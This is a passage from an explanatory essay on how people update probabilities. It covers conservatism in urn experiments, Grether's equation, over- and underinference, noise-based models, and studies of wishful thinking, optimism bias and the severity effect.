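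Suppose that 12 draws produce 8 red balls and 4 blue. A red ball is 7/3 times as likely to come from the mostly red urn as from the other, and a blue ball is 3/7 times as likely. Each blue ball therefore cancels one red ball, which leaves a lead of four reds:

odds = (7/3)^8 × (3/7)^4 = (7/3)^4 ≈ 29.6

These odds correspond to a probability of about 0.97, but most people give a much lower figure. *Conservatism in human information processing* (Edwards, 2013; first published in 1968) reported typical answers between 0.7 and 0.8, although 0.7 would be the right answer after a single red ball. People's opinions changed roughly in proportion to what Bayes' rule required, but too little, a pattern Edwards called conservatism. He estimated that people needed between two and five observations to change their minds as much as one observation should have changed them.

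### Grether's equation

In 1980 the economist David Grether introduced an equation that separates two ways of going wrong:

log posterior odds = c × log likelihood ratio + d × log prior odds

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence arrives. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence and is 7/3 for one red ball. Bayes' rule is the case where c and d are both 1. If c is below 1, the person learns too little from the evidence (underinference). If d is below 1, the person gives too little weight to the prior odds (base-rate neglect). Someone at the frozen lake who relies on the footprints alone has a c of 1 and a d of 0.

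Edwards's subjects should have moved from even odds to 29.6 to 1, but they stopped between 7 to 3 and 4 to 1. Their c was therefore between about 0.25 and 0.41. Their answers cannot be used to estimate d, because d multiplies the logarithm of the prior odds, which is 0 when the odds are even.

To measure d, the experimenter has to make one urn initially more likely than the other. Suppose the mostly red urn has a prior probability of 1/4, and the first ball is red. The correct odds are 1/3 × 7/3 = 7/9, a probability of 0.44. A person with c = 0.5 and d = 1 would say 0.34, while a person with c = 1 and d = 0.5 would say 0.57 and conclude that the urn is probably the mostly red one. If c and d are both 0.5, the answer is 0.47. Halving both shrinks the log odds without changing their sign, so the person still correctly thinks the other urn is more likely.

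The economist Daniel Benjamin reviewed this literature in 2019, including about 500 experimental treatments, from 21 papers, that had two possible states and two possible signals. He concluded that underinference is "by far the dominant direction of bias", and that c falls further below 1 as the evidence gets stronger. But none of these experiments in which people saw a single signal used evidence weaker than a ball from a 60/40 urn.

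### Weak and strong evidence

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested a much wider range. They told 500 people about a green deck and a purple deck, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and showed them one card from a deck that a computer had picked at random. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, so that participants could not easily calculate the exact proportions in their heads. The majority suit made up from just over 50 percent to about 95 percent of a deck. More accurate answers raised participants' chance of a $100 bonus.

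Nearly everyone moved in the right direction, and participants understood that some cards were stronger evidence than others. But they did not distinguish enough between them. They treated the weakest cards as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong, which agrees with the earlier studies in Benjamin's review. Measuring strength by the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, Augenblick and colleagues fitted the formula

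perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

Under this formula, a card that should move a person from 0.50 to 0.55 moves the average participant to about 0.565, while a card that should move them to 0.90 moves them to only 0.83. The average answer is correct when the card justifies 0.64. Earlier researchers had mostly used stronger evidence than that, so it is not surprising that they kept finding underinference.

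The formula does not fully account for Edwards's result. Extending it slightly beyond the range of the experiment, to a single card as strong as 8 red balls and 4 blue, gives an answer of 0.90, still well above 0.7 or 0.8. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the number of balls. Augenblick and colleagues confirmed an older finding that people react less to several pieces of evidence than to one piece of the same total strength.

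In a second experiment they also varied the prior, using probabilities of 1/4, 1/3 and 1/2. The average d was 0.98, so base-rate neglect was slight. It was significant when the evidence was strong and absent when the evidence was weak, and they think the weak cards may have brought the average closer to 1.

The pattern also appears outside card games. In a third experiment, 500 basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning as the score changed. They overreacted to baskets in the first quarter, when one basket means little, and underreacted in the fourth, when it can decide the game.

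Nobody knows the correct probability in betting and financial markets, so Augenblick and colleagues tested them using a property of Bayesian beliefs. On average, the squared changes in a Bayesian's probability add up to the uncertainty they remove. Someone who starts at 0.5 and eventually learns the outcome should have squared changes that average 0.25 in total. If an early hint justifies moving to 0.6 or 0.4 and the person moves to 0.7 or 0.3 instead, the squared changes, including later corrections, average 0.29 in total. Prices in sports betting and in options on American shares showed this kind of excess movement when the outcome was far off and news was weak, but the excess disappeared or reversed close to the end. The evidence from options is harder to interpret because their prices reflect attitudes to risk as well as beliefs.

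The error also depends on the question. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024) found that people given the same information underreacted when inferring the underlying state and overreacted when forecasting an outcome. With the urns, the first task is to say which urn is in use and the second is to predict the next ball. After 8 red balls and 4 blue, the probability that the next ball is red is only 0.69, even though the urn is almost certainly the mostly red one. A person's c for one question may therefore not hold for another.

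### Explanations from noise and limited computation

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, start from the fact that people often suspect their answers are wrong. After each answer in an urn task, they asked participants how sure they were that the correct probability lay within a window two percentage points wide around their answer. Cognitive uncertainty is the doubt measured by this kind of question, and participants expressed at least some of it in more than 90 percent of updating decisions.

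Their explanation is that a person who cannot work out the answer exactly arrives at a noisy version of it, and combines that with a default of 50:50. On average,

stated probability = w × correct probability + (1 − w) × 0.5

where w is smaller when the person's thinking is noisier. With a w of 0.54, the correct 0.97 becomes 0.75, in the middle of Edwards's range. People with more cognitive uncertainty did give answers closer to 50:50, and they were less sensitive both to the evidence and to base rates. When Enke and Graeber made the task harder, by writing the numbers as algebraic expressions or by adding a stage to the problem, uncertainty rose and answers moved further towards the middle. This is a difficulty for theories that treat c and d as fixed traits of a person. It also suggests that some of what looks like a systematic departure from Bayes' rule is an approximation that would improve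 with more computation.

The Bayesian sampler of Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, has a similar average formula but a different mechanism. In this model people estimate a probability by sampling, from memory as well as imagination. Someone who imagines one throw at a coconut and sees it hit should not conclude that every throw will hit. The Bayesian sampler therefore adds m imaginary successes and m imaginary failures to the count:

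estimate = (successes + m) / (N + 2m)

The formula applies Bayes' rule to a sample of N cases, starting from a prior that treats success and failure alike. The value of m describes how strongly the prior favours probabilities near 0.5. On average, the prior pulls the estimate towards 0.5, and the pull weakens as N grows. With N = 1 and m = 1, for example, one success gives an estimate of 2/3 rather than 1.

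Zhu and colleagues therefore regard conservatism as a sensible correction for small samples. It makes each estimate more accurate on average, provided the prior is about right, but it also makes the estimates inconsistent with one another. For the single coconut throw, the model gives a probability of 2/3 for a hit, 2/3 for a hit that knocks the coconut down, and 1/3 for a hit that does not. The last two should add up to the first, but they add up to 1.

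In a rival theory, Fintan Costello and Paul Watts attribute the same pull to memory, which sometimes records a success as a failure or the reverse. For simple events, their theory makes the same average predictions as the Bayesian sampler. Zhu and colleagues tested the two theories against each other using conditional probabilities, such as the chance that a day is icy given that it is frosty. The memory theory predicts that certain sums and differences of people's judgments will average zero. The Bayesian sampler predicts totals above zero for two rare and closely related events, like ice and frost, and below zero for two common ones. In two experiments the Bayesian sampler fitted the average judgments better, though which theory best fits the spread of individual answers depends on the assumed sample size. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) later extended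 the approach to choices, confidence and response times.

Zhu and colleagues concentrate on simple estimates, so applying their model to the urns requires an extra assumption, here that people somehow reach the correct 0.97 internally and then sample from it. Zhu and colleagues estimate m at 0.27 from the way English speakers use phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely". With that value, a person who drew one case would answer 0.80 on average, and larger samples would give higher answers. The model's lowest average answer is therefore at the top of Edwards's range. Lower answers require a larger m or a separate mistake in combining the balls.

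Weak evidence is a harder test for both explanations. If a ball justifies moving from 0.50 to 0.55, a pull towards 0.5 should produce an average answer below 0.55. Augenblick and colleagues found that people instead moved too far. They propose that people know which way to move but are unsure how far, so they shift their estimate towards the effect of a typical piece of evidence, which makes weak evidence seem stronger and strong evidence seem weaker. Enke and Graeber's experiments did not include evidence weak enough to distinguish this account from a pull towards 0.5.

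Augenblick and colleagues also measured cognitive uncertainty. People who felt less sure were less sensitive to the strength of the evidence, as Enke and Graeber would expect, but this made them overreact more when the cards gave weak evidence. The measure seems to pick up real noise, and the disagreement is about which value noisy answers are pulled towards. A person who does not know which way the evidence points has good reason to stay near the starting point, so the pull towards 50:50 may describe those cases better.

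A third group of researchers combines selective attention with cognitive noise. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, suppose that people first simplify the problem by focusing on whatever stands out, and then process the simplified problem imprecisely. They predict overreaction when the environment is complex and the signals are noisy. With an even prior, a stronger pull towards 50:50 would instead produce more underreaction.

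### What the errors cost

None of these explanations involves a change in what the person wants. To see how an updating error affects the pursuit of a goal, suppose an agent can pay $1 for each ball it draws from one of the 70/30 urns, and wins $100 if it names the urn correctly when it stops. The starting odds are even. An exact Bayesian earns the most on average by stopping when one colour leads by four balls, which makes it about 97 percent sure. A rule of stopping at 96 percent has the same effect.

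We can give the same rule to an agent with a c of 0.4, near the top of the range for Edwards's subjects, and to one with a c of 2, which treats each ball as evidence twice as strong as it is.

| Agent | Lead at which it stops | How often it is right | Average number of draws | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian, c = 1 | 4 | 97% | 9.3 | $87 |
| Underinference, c = 0.4 | 10 | Over 99.9% | 25.0 | $75 |
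| Overinference, c = 2 | 2 | 84% | 3.4 | $81 |

All three agents want the money, and each would stop drawing if the balls became too expensive. The underinferring agent acts too late. It is right more often than the Bayesian, but the extra balls cost more than the extra accuracy is worth. The overinferring agent acts too early.

Base-rate neglect can make an agent choose the wrong option. If the mostly red urn has a prior probability of 1/4 and the agent must name an urn after seeing one red ball, it should name the mostly blue urn, which is correct 56 percent of the time. An agent with a c of 1 and a d of 0.5 names the mostly red urn and is right 44 percent of the time. An agent with both at 0.5 is also badly calibrated, but it names the same urn as the Bayesian and is right just as often. The harm from an error thus depends on whether it moves the agent's probability past a threshold where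 the best choice changes.

People make similar mistakes when they buy information. In the working-paper version of their study, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) let participants buy up to three signals of varying strength. Participants bought more weak signals and fewer strong ones than would have maximised their payoffs.

An observer who sees only the draws could easily mistake the underinferring agent for an exact Bayesian, which would also wait for a lead of ten if naming the right urn were worth between about $9,000 and $21,000 to it. Asking for probabilities would distinguish them, because at a lead of ten the Bayesian would say 0.9998 and the underinferring agent would say 0.97.

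### A baseline for wishful thinking

Participants in the urn experiments have no stake in which urn is in use, and they earn more for accurate answers whichever it is. Augenblick and colleagues found that neither the colour of the deck nor the suit of the card explained their results. If the colours are swapped, the error should change direction too, whereas an error caused by a wish would keep favouring the same urn.

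Suppose a second group of people each receive $100 if the urn is mostly red, whatever they say. After 8 red balls and 4 blue they answer 0.80 on average, and after 4 red and 8 blue they answer 0.30. The correct answers are 0.97 and 0.03, so they look too pessimistic after good news and too optimistic after bad news.

Exponential tilting gives a simpler description. It adds the same amount to the log odds whatever the evidence, so it appears in Grether's equation as an extra term:

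log posterior odds = c × log likelihood ratio + d × log prior odds + β × (utility if mostly red − utility if mostly blue)

The log odds of the two answers are +1.39 and −0.85. Half their difference, 1.12, measures the reaction to the evidence and gives a c of 0.33. Their average, 0.27, measures the effect of the wish. Without a stake, the same people would have answered about 0.75 and 0.25, so the wish raised both answers by about five percentage points. This calculation assumes that c is the same for good and bad news, which experiments on asymmetric updating give reason to doubt.

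Researchers can check the result against a comparison group without a stake, but the groups need equally strong reasons to think carefully. A large prize may lead people to draw larger samples, as Zhu and colleagues note, and so reduce conservatism without causing wishful thinking.

The good and bad news must also be equally strong. Suppose someone who hopes for the mostly red urn gets weak good news that justifies a probability of 0.55 for that urn, and on another occasion strong bad news that justifies 0.10. Under the formula of Augenblick and colleagues, a person with no wishes would answer about 0.565 and 0.17. Both answers are too high, so an observer who compared them only with Bayes' rule would mistake this person for an optimist. If the good news were strong and the bad news weak, the same person would look like a pessimist.

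## How people update on good and bad news

Someone who hopes for the mostly red urn may react more strongly to each red ball than to each blue one. In Grether's equation, c would be larger for good news than for bad. Psychologists call this asymmetric updating. Exponential tilting shifts the log odds by a fixed amount, which enough evidence will outweigh, whereas asymmetric updating adds a little optimism with every piece of news.

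The two forms of wishful thinking require different experiments. Researchers look for asymmetric updating by comparing people's reactions to good and bad news. Finding a tilt requires comparing people who have the same evidence but hope for different things.

### News about intelligence and looks

Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, ranked participants in groups of ten by their IQ test scores or by how attractive other participants found them. Each participant estimated their probability of holding each rank, learned whether they ranked above or below one randomly chosen member of the group, and then revised their estimates.

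Bayes' rule applies in the same way to good and bad news. A participant who assigns a 10 percent probability to each of ten ranks has an expected rank of 5.5. Learning that they rank above a random member of the group should move this to 3.7, and learning that they rank below one should move it equally far in the other direction, to 7.3. Participants came fairly close to Bayes' rule after good news. After bad news, they neglected the strength of the evidence, their revisions were much harder to predict, and they were averse to learning more. In a neutral control, the direction of the news made no difference.

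In a larger study, *Managing Self-Confidence*, Markus Möbius and colleagues gave 656 undergraduates an IQ test and asked how likely each thought it was that they had scored in the top half. The students then received four signals, each with a 75 percent chance of being correct. A student who starts at 50 percent should move to 75 percent after one good signal and to 25 percent after one bad one. The students moved too little in both directions and gave substantially more weight to the good signals. Both errors were much smaller in a control experiment that did not involve the students' egos.

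Suppose a student has a c of 0.4 for good signals and 0.3 for bad ones. Two good signals and two bad ones should cancel out, but they raise this student's estimated probability of being in the top half from 0.50 to 0.55. With more signals, a student in the bottom half would still slowly learn the truth, because bad signals outnumber good ones three to one, and three reactions of 0.3 outweigh one of 0.4. The student would become more and more confident of being in the top half only if good signals counted more than three times as much as bad ones.

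*Good news and bad news are still news* (Coutts, 2018) compared news about people's own abilities, news about money and news that people had no reason to care about. Updating was asymmetric in all three cases, including the neutral one, so wishes are unlikely to be the cause. Coutts attributes the asymmetry to a kind of confirmation bias that depends on the order in which signals arrived, and finds that people's final probabilities were still close to those given by Bayes' rule. In the working-paper version (Coutts, 2017), bad news counted for more than good news. *Belief updating* (Barron, 2021) found no asymmetry when people learned about their chances of winning money. Individuals varied a great deal, but no sizeable group updated asymmetrically.

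The case for asymmetric updating is therefore stronger for news about oneself than for news about money, but Coutts's results count against it even for news about oneself. None of this rules out a tilt, because comparing only the reactions to good and bad news would miss it.

### The risks of everyday life

A third line of research examines people's beliefs about their own futures. In 2011 Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Ray Dolan asked 19 people in a brain scanner to estimate their chances of suffering 80 kinds of misfortune, such as cancer or car theft. After each estimate, the participants saw how often the event happens to people like them, and later they estimated their own chances again. They changed their estimates more after good news (an average risk lower than their own estimate) than after bad news (a higher one).

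Punit Shah, Adam Harris, Ulrike Hahn and others objected in 2016 that unbiased people would produce the same result. Discover's *The Myth of the Optimism Bias?* explains that their argument depends on most misfortunes being rare. If an event happens to 10 percent of people, and answers have to lie between 3 and 77 percent, a participant can overestimate the risk by 67 points but underestimate it by only 7. Good news about rare misfortunes can therefore differ from a participant's estimate by much more than bad news can.

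A further difficulty is that a person's own risk may differ from the average for good reasons. Someone who drives very little might put their odds of a car accident at half the average. If they guess that 40 percent of people have such an accident, they will put their own risk at 25 percent. They then learn that the true average is 30 percent. This is better than they thought, so their estimate of their own risk should fall to about 18 percent. But an experimenter who compares the 30 with the 25 will classify it as bad news. The driver has followed Bayes' rule exactly but appears to have become more optimistic because of bad news. For people who think themselves riskier than average, the opposite mistake can occur, with bad news classified as good. The mistakes cancel out only if there are about as many of these people.

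Neil Garrett and Tali Sharot have defended the original finding in several papers. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias* (2014), they asked people to estimate risks in the population as well as their own. Prior beliefs could explain the asymmetry in estimates for the population, but the asymmetry in people's estimates for themselves persisted under different definitions of good news. In *Optimistic update bias holds firm* (2017), they also found optimistic updating about pleasant events. Rarity should have the opposite effect for these events, because people can overestimate a rare event by more than they can underestimate it, and learning that a pleasant event is rarer than they thought is bad news.

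In *Optimism where there is none*, Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022) tried the method on events that people neither hope for nor fear. In four experiments, three with 100 participants and one with 200, they reported that people changed their estimates more after learning that they had overestimated an event's probability than after learning that they had underestimated it. The events gave people nothing to be optimistic about, so the method itself must have produced the asymmetry.

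Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, analysed the same data with four other measures. The asymmetry was clear in the first experiment and mostly absent in the rest. They conclude that the asymmetry was not real, which is probably too strong, because when they pooled all 500 participants, one measure showed a clear asymmetry (p = 0.001) and the other three fell just short of the usual significance threshold (p = 0.06 or 0.07).

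Garrett and Sharot's new experiment is more persuasive. They asked 100 people about 39 events, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks, and analysed only the events that each participant rated as neutral, about 19 per person. The true frequencies ranged from 10 to 70 percent, with a midpoint of 40 percent that matched the midpoint of the answer scale. With these events, participants updated equally whether the true frequency was higher or lower than they expected, whichever analysis Garrett and Sharot used.

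Garrett and Sharot attribute the asymmetry that Burton and colleagues found with neutral events partly to the frequencies of those events and the answer scale used. This concedes a good deal to the critics. Both sides now accept that a badly balanced version of the task can make unbiased people look biased, though they still disagree about whether the original version was badly balanced. People may well be optimistic about their own futures, but a study of this kind can show it only if neutral events on the same scale produce no asymmetry.

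### Optimal expectations and exponential tilting

In 2005 Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker proposed a model of how far people should go if they believe what they want to. As in Caplin and Leahy's model, a rosier belief makes looking forward more pleasant. But here the harm comes from acting on the belief, because the results depend on the true probabilities. Brunnermeier and Parker used the term "optimal expectations" for the beliefs that give the largest total benefit from anticipation and actual results.

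Suppose the agent at the frozen lake gets as much utility from looking forward to an outcome as from the outcome itself. If it crosses while believing the ice will hold with probability q, its anticipation is worth 10q − 50(1 − q), and the crossing itself is worth −2 on average, as before. The total is largest when q = 1, where it is 10 − 2 = 8, compared with 0 for staying ashore. The agent therefore becomes certain the ice will hold, and crosses.

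Beliefs stop short of certainty when each bit of extra optimism makes the agent's choices a little worse. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, work out such a case, in which a person earns money by stating accurate probabilities. In a simplified version, p is the probability of the good outcome that the evidence supports, and q is the one the person adopts. M is the prize for accuracy, and A is how much more pleasant it is to be certain of the good outcome than to be certain of the bad one. Adopting q adds A(q − p) to the person's anticipation and takes M(q − p)²/2 from their expected earnings. Setting the derivative of the difference to zero gives

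q − p = A / M

With A = 2 and M = 20, the person overestimates the probability by 0.10. Overestimating by the first 0.01 adds 0.02 in pleasure and costs only 0.001 in earnings, so a little self-deception is always worthwhile. The lost earnings grow with the square of the error, so any increase beyond 0.10 loses more in earnings than it adds in pleasure. Engelmann and colleagues also include a mental cost of self-deception, which is higher when the evidence is clearer. With this cost included, M in the formula becomes M + 2λ, where λ is the size of the mental cost.

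Doubling the prize for accuracy halves the bias under optimal expectations if there is no mental cost. But it has no direct effect under exponential tilting, because the tilt depends on what the person stands to gain or lose from the event, not on what a mistaken belief would cost them.

The predictions also differ when the danger grows. If falling through the ice becomes three times as bad, with a utility of −150, crossing is worth −22 on average. The agent with optimal expectations would get a total of 10 − 22 = −12 from crossing, so it stays ashore. Under exponential tilting with β = 0.01, the same change makes the agent *more* confident. Its probability that the ice will hold rises from 0.88 to 0.95, crossing seems to be worth +2.3, and it walks out. (Caplin and Leahy's agent, which counts the cost of deceiving itself when it compares acts, would stay.)

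If all the stakes triple, both pleasant and unpleasant, the agent with optimal expectations behaves as it did before, because its anticipation and its losses grow in proportion. The tilted agent again becomes more confident.

### Recognising patterns under threat of a shock

Engelmann and colleagues randomly assigned people to fear a pattern on a screen, which researchers can't do with a disease like cancer. In their first experiment, 60 people in Amsterdam saw a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. In each trial, a tilt in one of the two directions meant a one-in-three chance of a painful electric shock within eight seconds of answering. Participants' answers didn't affect whether they were shocked, and they earned more for being accurate, so they had an incentive to report what they saw.

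Participants identified the pattern correctly 72.3 percent of the time when it was safe and 68.6 percent when it was dangerous. Engelmann and colleagues measure wishful thinking by this gap, and they found a similar effect in a replication with 50 people. Participants also reported how confident they were, under a payment rule that rewards honesty whatever a person's attitude to risk, and their confidence showed the same bias. On average, they put the probability that they had seen the dangerous pattern at 48.6 percent, although it appeared half the time. A Bayesian's probabilities should average to the true frequency even if fear makes the patterns harder to see, so this small difference suggests that participants' beliefs were biased as well as noisy.

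Three online experiments replaced the shocks with losses of money. The gap in accuracy between safe and dangerous patterns was about 17 percentage points among 221 people who did the same task, 4 points among 426 people who had to combine eight patterns, and 8 points among 407 people who judged whether most of 100 dots were red or blue. Over all four experiments, accuracy averaged 78.1 percent for safe patterns and 69.8 percent for dangerous ones. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the threat reduced accuracy above chance by almost a third.

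Unusual utilities might still explain the answers, as they explained Mr Smith's bets. A participant who enjoyed money less after a shock would have a reason to answer "safe". This is unlikely here, because the accuracy payments were for trials drawn at random from the whole session and came long after most of the shocks. In the experiments with money, the same reasoning would favour answering "dangerous", because a participant who has just lost money is slightly poorer and should, if anything, value the accuracy payment more.

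#### What changed the bias, and what did not

Engelmann and colleagues raised the payment for accuracy by a factor of 20 to 200. In the first experiment, the gap shrank by a statistically insignificant 1.4 points when the prize rose from €1 to €20. In the second, it was 16.6 points with a prize of £0.10 and 17.0 with a prize of £8. Participants took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder when the prize was high, so they had noticed the difference. An earlier experiment by Mayraz also found that larger rewards for accuracy did not reduce wishful thinking.

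This is what exponential tilting predicts. Optimal expectations can account for it only if the mental burden of self-deception is so large that the payment hardly matters. But both theories also predict that the bias should grow with the size of the threatened loss. When the loss rose from £0.10 to £5, the gap grew by only 2.7 points, or about a sixth, which could have been chance. In the theories' defence, a loss fifty times as large may not be fifty times as frightening. Participants' anxiety ratings also rose modestly, from 3.39 out of 5 for the small loss to 4.15 for the large one, though a five-point scale is not a measure of utility.

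The clarity of the evidence had a more reliable effect. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 2.5 points for easy and medium patterns and about 8 for the hardest. Exponential tilting also has its largest effect on probabilities near 0.5. It predicts a gap roughly one and a half times as large at 60 percent accuracy as at 80 percent. The observed difference was in the same direction but larger.

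Payments for accuracy did help some people in the dot experiment, where participants had up to 40 seconds and could count the dots. Just over half never counted and were right 73 percent of the time. Those who always counted were right 88 percent of the time and showed no significant wishful thinking. Among those who sometimes counted, a higher payment reduced the gap. The money seems to have worked by giving people a reason to look more carefully, which left less room for self-deception.

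Engelmann and colleagues therefore suggest a different model, in which people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit but not beyond it. The limit depends on how clear the evidence is. People do not weigh the pleasure of a false belief against its drawbacks each time, and the process may be largely automatic.

A fifth experiment, with 600 people, compared losses with gains. One group started with £16 and lost £0.50 whenever one of the patterns appeared, while the other started with nothing and gained £0.50 whenever the good pattern appeared. Both groups could expect to end with £8. The loss group showed about 14 points of wishful thinking. The gain group was about 5 points more accurate on the disappointing patterns, which looks like pessimism.

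Hedging may explain some of this pessimism. A participant who answered that there was no gain could hope to receive either the gain or the accuracy payment. The effect was small and not significant among people who described themselves as willing to take risks, as one would expect if the others were hedging. The hedgers' answers would then reflect a desire for insurance rather than a belief, which is another example of the identification problem.

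| Change | Bias under optimal expectations | Bias under exponential tilting | Result for Engelmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher payment for accuracy | Falls, unless the mental cost dominates | No direct effect | No overall fall, but a fall among some who counted the dots |
| Larger loss | Rises | Rises | At most a small rise |
| Less clear evidence | Rises, if self-deception is then easier | Rises near 0.5 | Rises |
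| Gains instead of losses, for the same final sums | Unchanged | Unchanged | Reverses |

The last row assumes that utility depends only on how much money people end up with. A defender of either theory could instead measure utility from the starting point, so that losing £0.50 hurts more than gaining £0.50 pleases. This would weaken the bias for gains but not reverse it.

The difference between gains and losses may also explain why earlier laboratory experiments, which mostly used gains, disagreed so much. Mayraz found wishful thinking, but a later replication attempt found pessimism. A 2007 meta-analysis by Zlatan Krizan and Paul Windschitl found that people tend to predict the outcomes they want, but found no such bias in the probabilities they stated. Probabilities are better evidence of wishful thinking because a prediction is partly a choice, and a football fan may predict a win out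 of loyalty. This makes the biased confidence ratings in the shock experiment particularly useful.

People also differed consistently in how much wishful thinking they showed. Participants' wishful thinking in one half of the trials correlated at about 0.5 with their wishful thinking in the other half. Most showed some, and a minority showed the opposite bias. A single value of β for everyone would therefore fit badly.

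### When optimism helps

In the second experiment, wishful thinking lowered accuracy on dangerous patterns by about 11 points when the prize was £8, compared with trials without a threat. This cost participants about £0.87 on average, or roughly ten minutes' pay on the website where they worked. Outside the laboratory, optimism can also help, especially for people who would otherwise give up.

Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole argued in 2002 that self-confidence can make up for a weak will. Suppose a student can do work that lowers their utility by 10 today, for an even chance of a reward worth 30 next year. The work is worth doing, since 0.5 × 30 − 10 = +5. But if the student gives next year's reward only half its proper weight when it is time to start, the chance of getting it seems worth only 7.5, and the student does nothing. A student who believed the chance of success was 0.7 would value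 that chance at 10.5 and do the work. So would a student with accurate beliefs for whom the reward was worth 42.

The same optimism can hurt someone with no such weakness. If the true chance of success is 0.3, the project loses 1 unit on average, and a patient person with accurate beliefs will decline it. The same shift in log odds as before raises their estimate from 0.3 to 0.5, so the project seems to gain 5 units on average and they take it on. Optimism therefore helps when it offsets another error, but leads people to take bad risks when there is no error to offset or when it goes too far.

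The effect of optimism also depends on what the person is optimistic about. The student works harder because of optimism that work will bring results, but someone who finds a lump and believes it is probably harmless has less reason to act. Suppose the lump has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous, seeing a doctor lowers utility by 2 units, and early treatment of a dangerous lump would raise it by 40. The visit is worth 0.1 × 40 − 2 = +2. If the person believed the risk was 4 percent, the visit would seem to be worth −0.4, and they would stay at home. Engelmann makes a similar distinction in *Making the future too bright* (2024). He describes wishful thinking as a way of coping with anxiety but worries about people who avoid medical help because they think everything will be fine.

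The comfort of optimistic beliefs may have value in itself. *Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* cites evidence that people with depression judge their own performance less optimistically and more accurately than people without depression do, and that positive biases may protect self-esteem and life satisfaction. This evidence does not show that losing optimism causes depression. People can also be too pessimistic and overestimate the risk of disasters.

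Optimism does the least harm when a person keeps learning. *Optimism as a Prior Belief about the Probability of Future Reward* describes an experiment in which optimistic people overestimated the chance that an unfamiliar image would bring a reward, but the bias disappeared as their uncertainty fell. They had started with an optimistic prior and then updated normally. Learning can correct optimism in this way only if people get the evidence. Engelmann and colleagues mention people at risk of Huntington's disease, who tend to be optimistic about their health and reluctant to take the test that would settle the question.

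## Why severe outcomes are judged more likely

In some experiments, people judge a dreaded outcome more likely than a harmless one on the same evidence. Psychologists call this the severity effect. It is the opposite of wishful thinking, which should make the dreaded outcome seem less likely.

Everyday judgements cannot establish that severity makes an outcome seem more likely, because severe events are usually rarer than mild ones and people tend to overestimate the probability of any rare event. When weather forecasters overstate the chance of a severe storm, they may do so because such storms are rare. A fair test needs two outcomes that are equally likely and differ only in how bad they are.

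### The poisoned orchard

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, built such a test around pictures of an orchard. Each picture had 2,236 cells representing apple trees, with grey for trees that bore good apples and yellow for trees that bore bad ones. Some participants read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous and that the farmer's young daughter often picked fruit there. Others read that the bad apples were only sour. Both groups saw the same three pictures, in which yellow trees made up less than 5 percent, 50 percent and more than 90 percent of the orchard. They estimated the chance that the daughter would get a bad apple if she picked one at random.

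The 73 participants in the analysis gave higher estimates for poison than for sourness at all three levels. The effect appeared again in two more experiments, one with 100 new participants and one with 227 who saw different colours and more closely matched stories. The effect was small, and the test statistics imply an average difference of about five percentage points in the first experiment and about three in the other two. But any difference is surprising, because the story was fictional and nobody gained or lost anything by their answer.

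For the picture with the fewest yellow trees, the group with sour apples already guessed too high, at 13 percent on average, and the group with poisonous apples guessed even higher. The poison therefore did not simply make people look more carefully.

Estimates depended on whether anyone could still do something about the danger. In a fourth experiment, all 192 participants read about poisonous apples. Half learned that the farmer had no feasible steps left. The other half learned that he was considering an electric fence, which carried a small risk of its own, and wanted their estimate to help him decide. The second group's estimates were about three points higher on average, although the groups did not differ on the picture with the most yellow trees, where estimates had little room to rise. Fear of the poison cannot easily explain this, because the apples were equally deadly in both stories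 and people tend to be more afraid of what they cannot control.

In a fifth experiment, 205 participants estimated the chance that debris from training aircraft would fall on either a town or a wasteland. Estimates were higher for the town when the air force had asked for the figure and might train elsewhere, but not clearly different when it had no other airspace. This evidence is weaker because the two effects did not differ significantly. Harris also ran two experiments, with 61 and 110 participants, using a story about a bomber that had to release its bomb over either a city or empty fields. Nobody in the story could prevent the danger, and he found no severity effect in either experiment.

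Engelmann and colleagues' participants seem to have erred in the opposite direction, as they were worse at recognising a pattern when it threatened them with a shock. They faced the threat themselves, and their answers could not prevent it. An anxious person who can do nothing about a threat may look for comfort, while an adviser whose estimate could save a child may prefer to warn of the danger.

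### Kisses, shocks and prices

Severity may also change how people act on a probability they already know. Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked 40 people to choose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When both prizes were certain, 35 percent chose the kiss. When each prize had only a 1 percent chance, 70 percent did. This reversal violates expected utility theory, because reducing both chances to 1 percent divides both expected utilities by 100 and leaves their order the same.

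In another study by Rottenstreich and Hsee, people imagined an experiment that might end in a painful but harmless electric shock or in a $20 penalty. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) reports that the median participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. For the penalty, the amount rose 18-fold. Rottenstreich and Hsee conclude that when outcomes are emotional, people respond strongly to the difference between impossible and possible, but only weakly to differences between intermediate probabilities.

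These participants knew the probabilities, so they did not misjudge them. The decision weight, the number that would have to replace the probability to explain a choice, may have changed, but even that is not certain. Suppose someone would pay $6.97 to avoid the worry of waiting, whatever the odds, and another $3.06 to avoid the shock itself. With perfectly accurate probabilities, this person would pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of the shock and $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. A price that varies little with the probability may therefore reflect a dislike of waiting in dread, which is part of utility.

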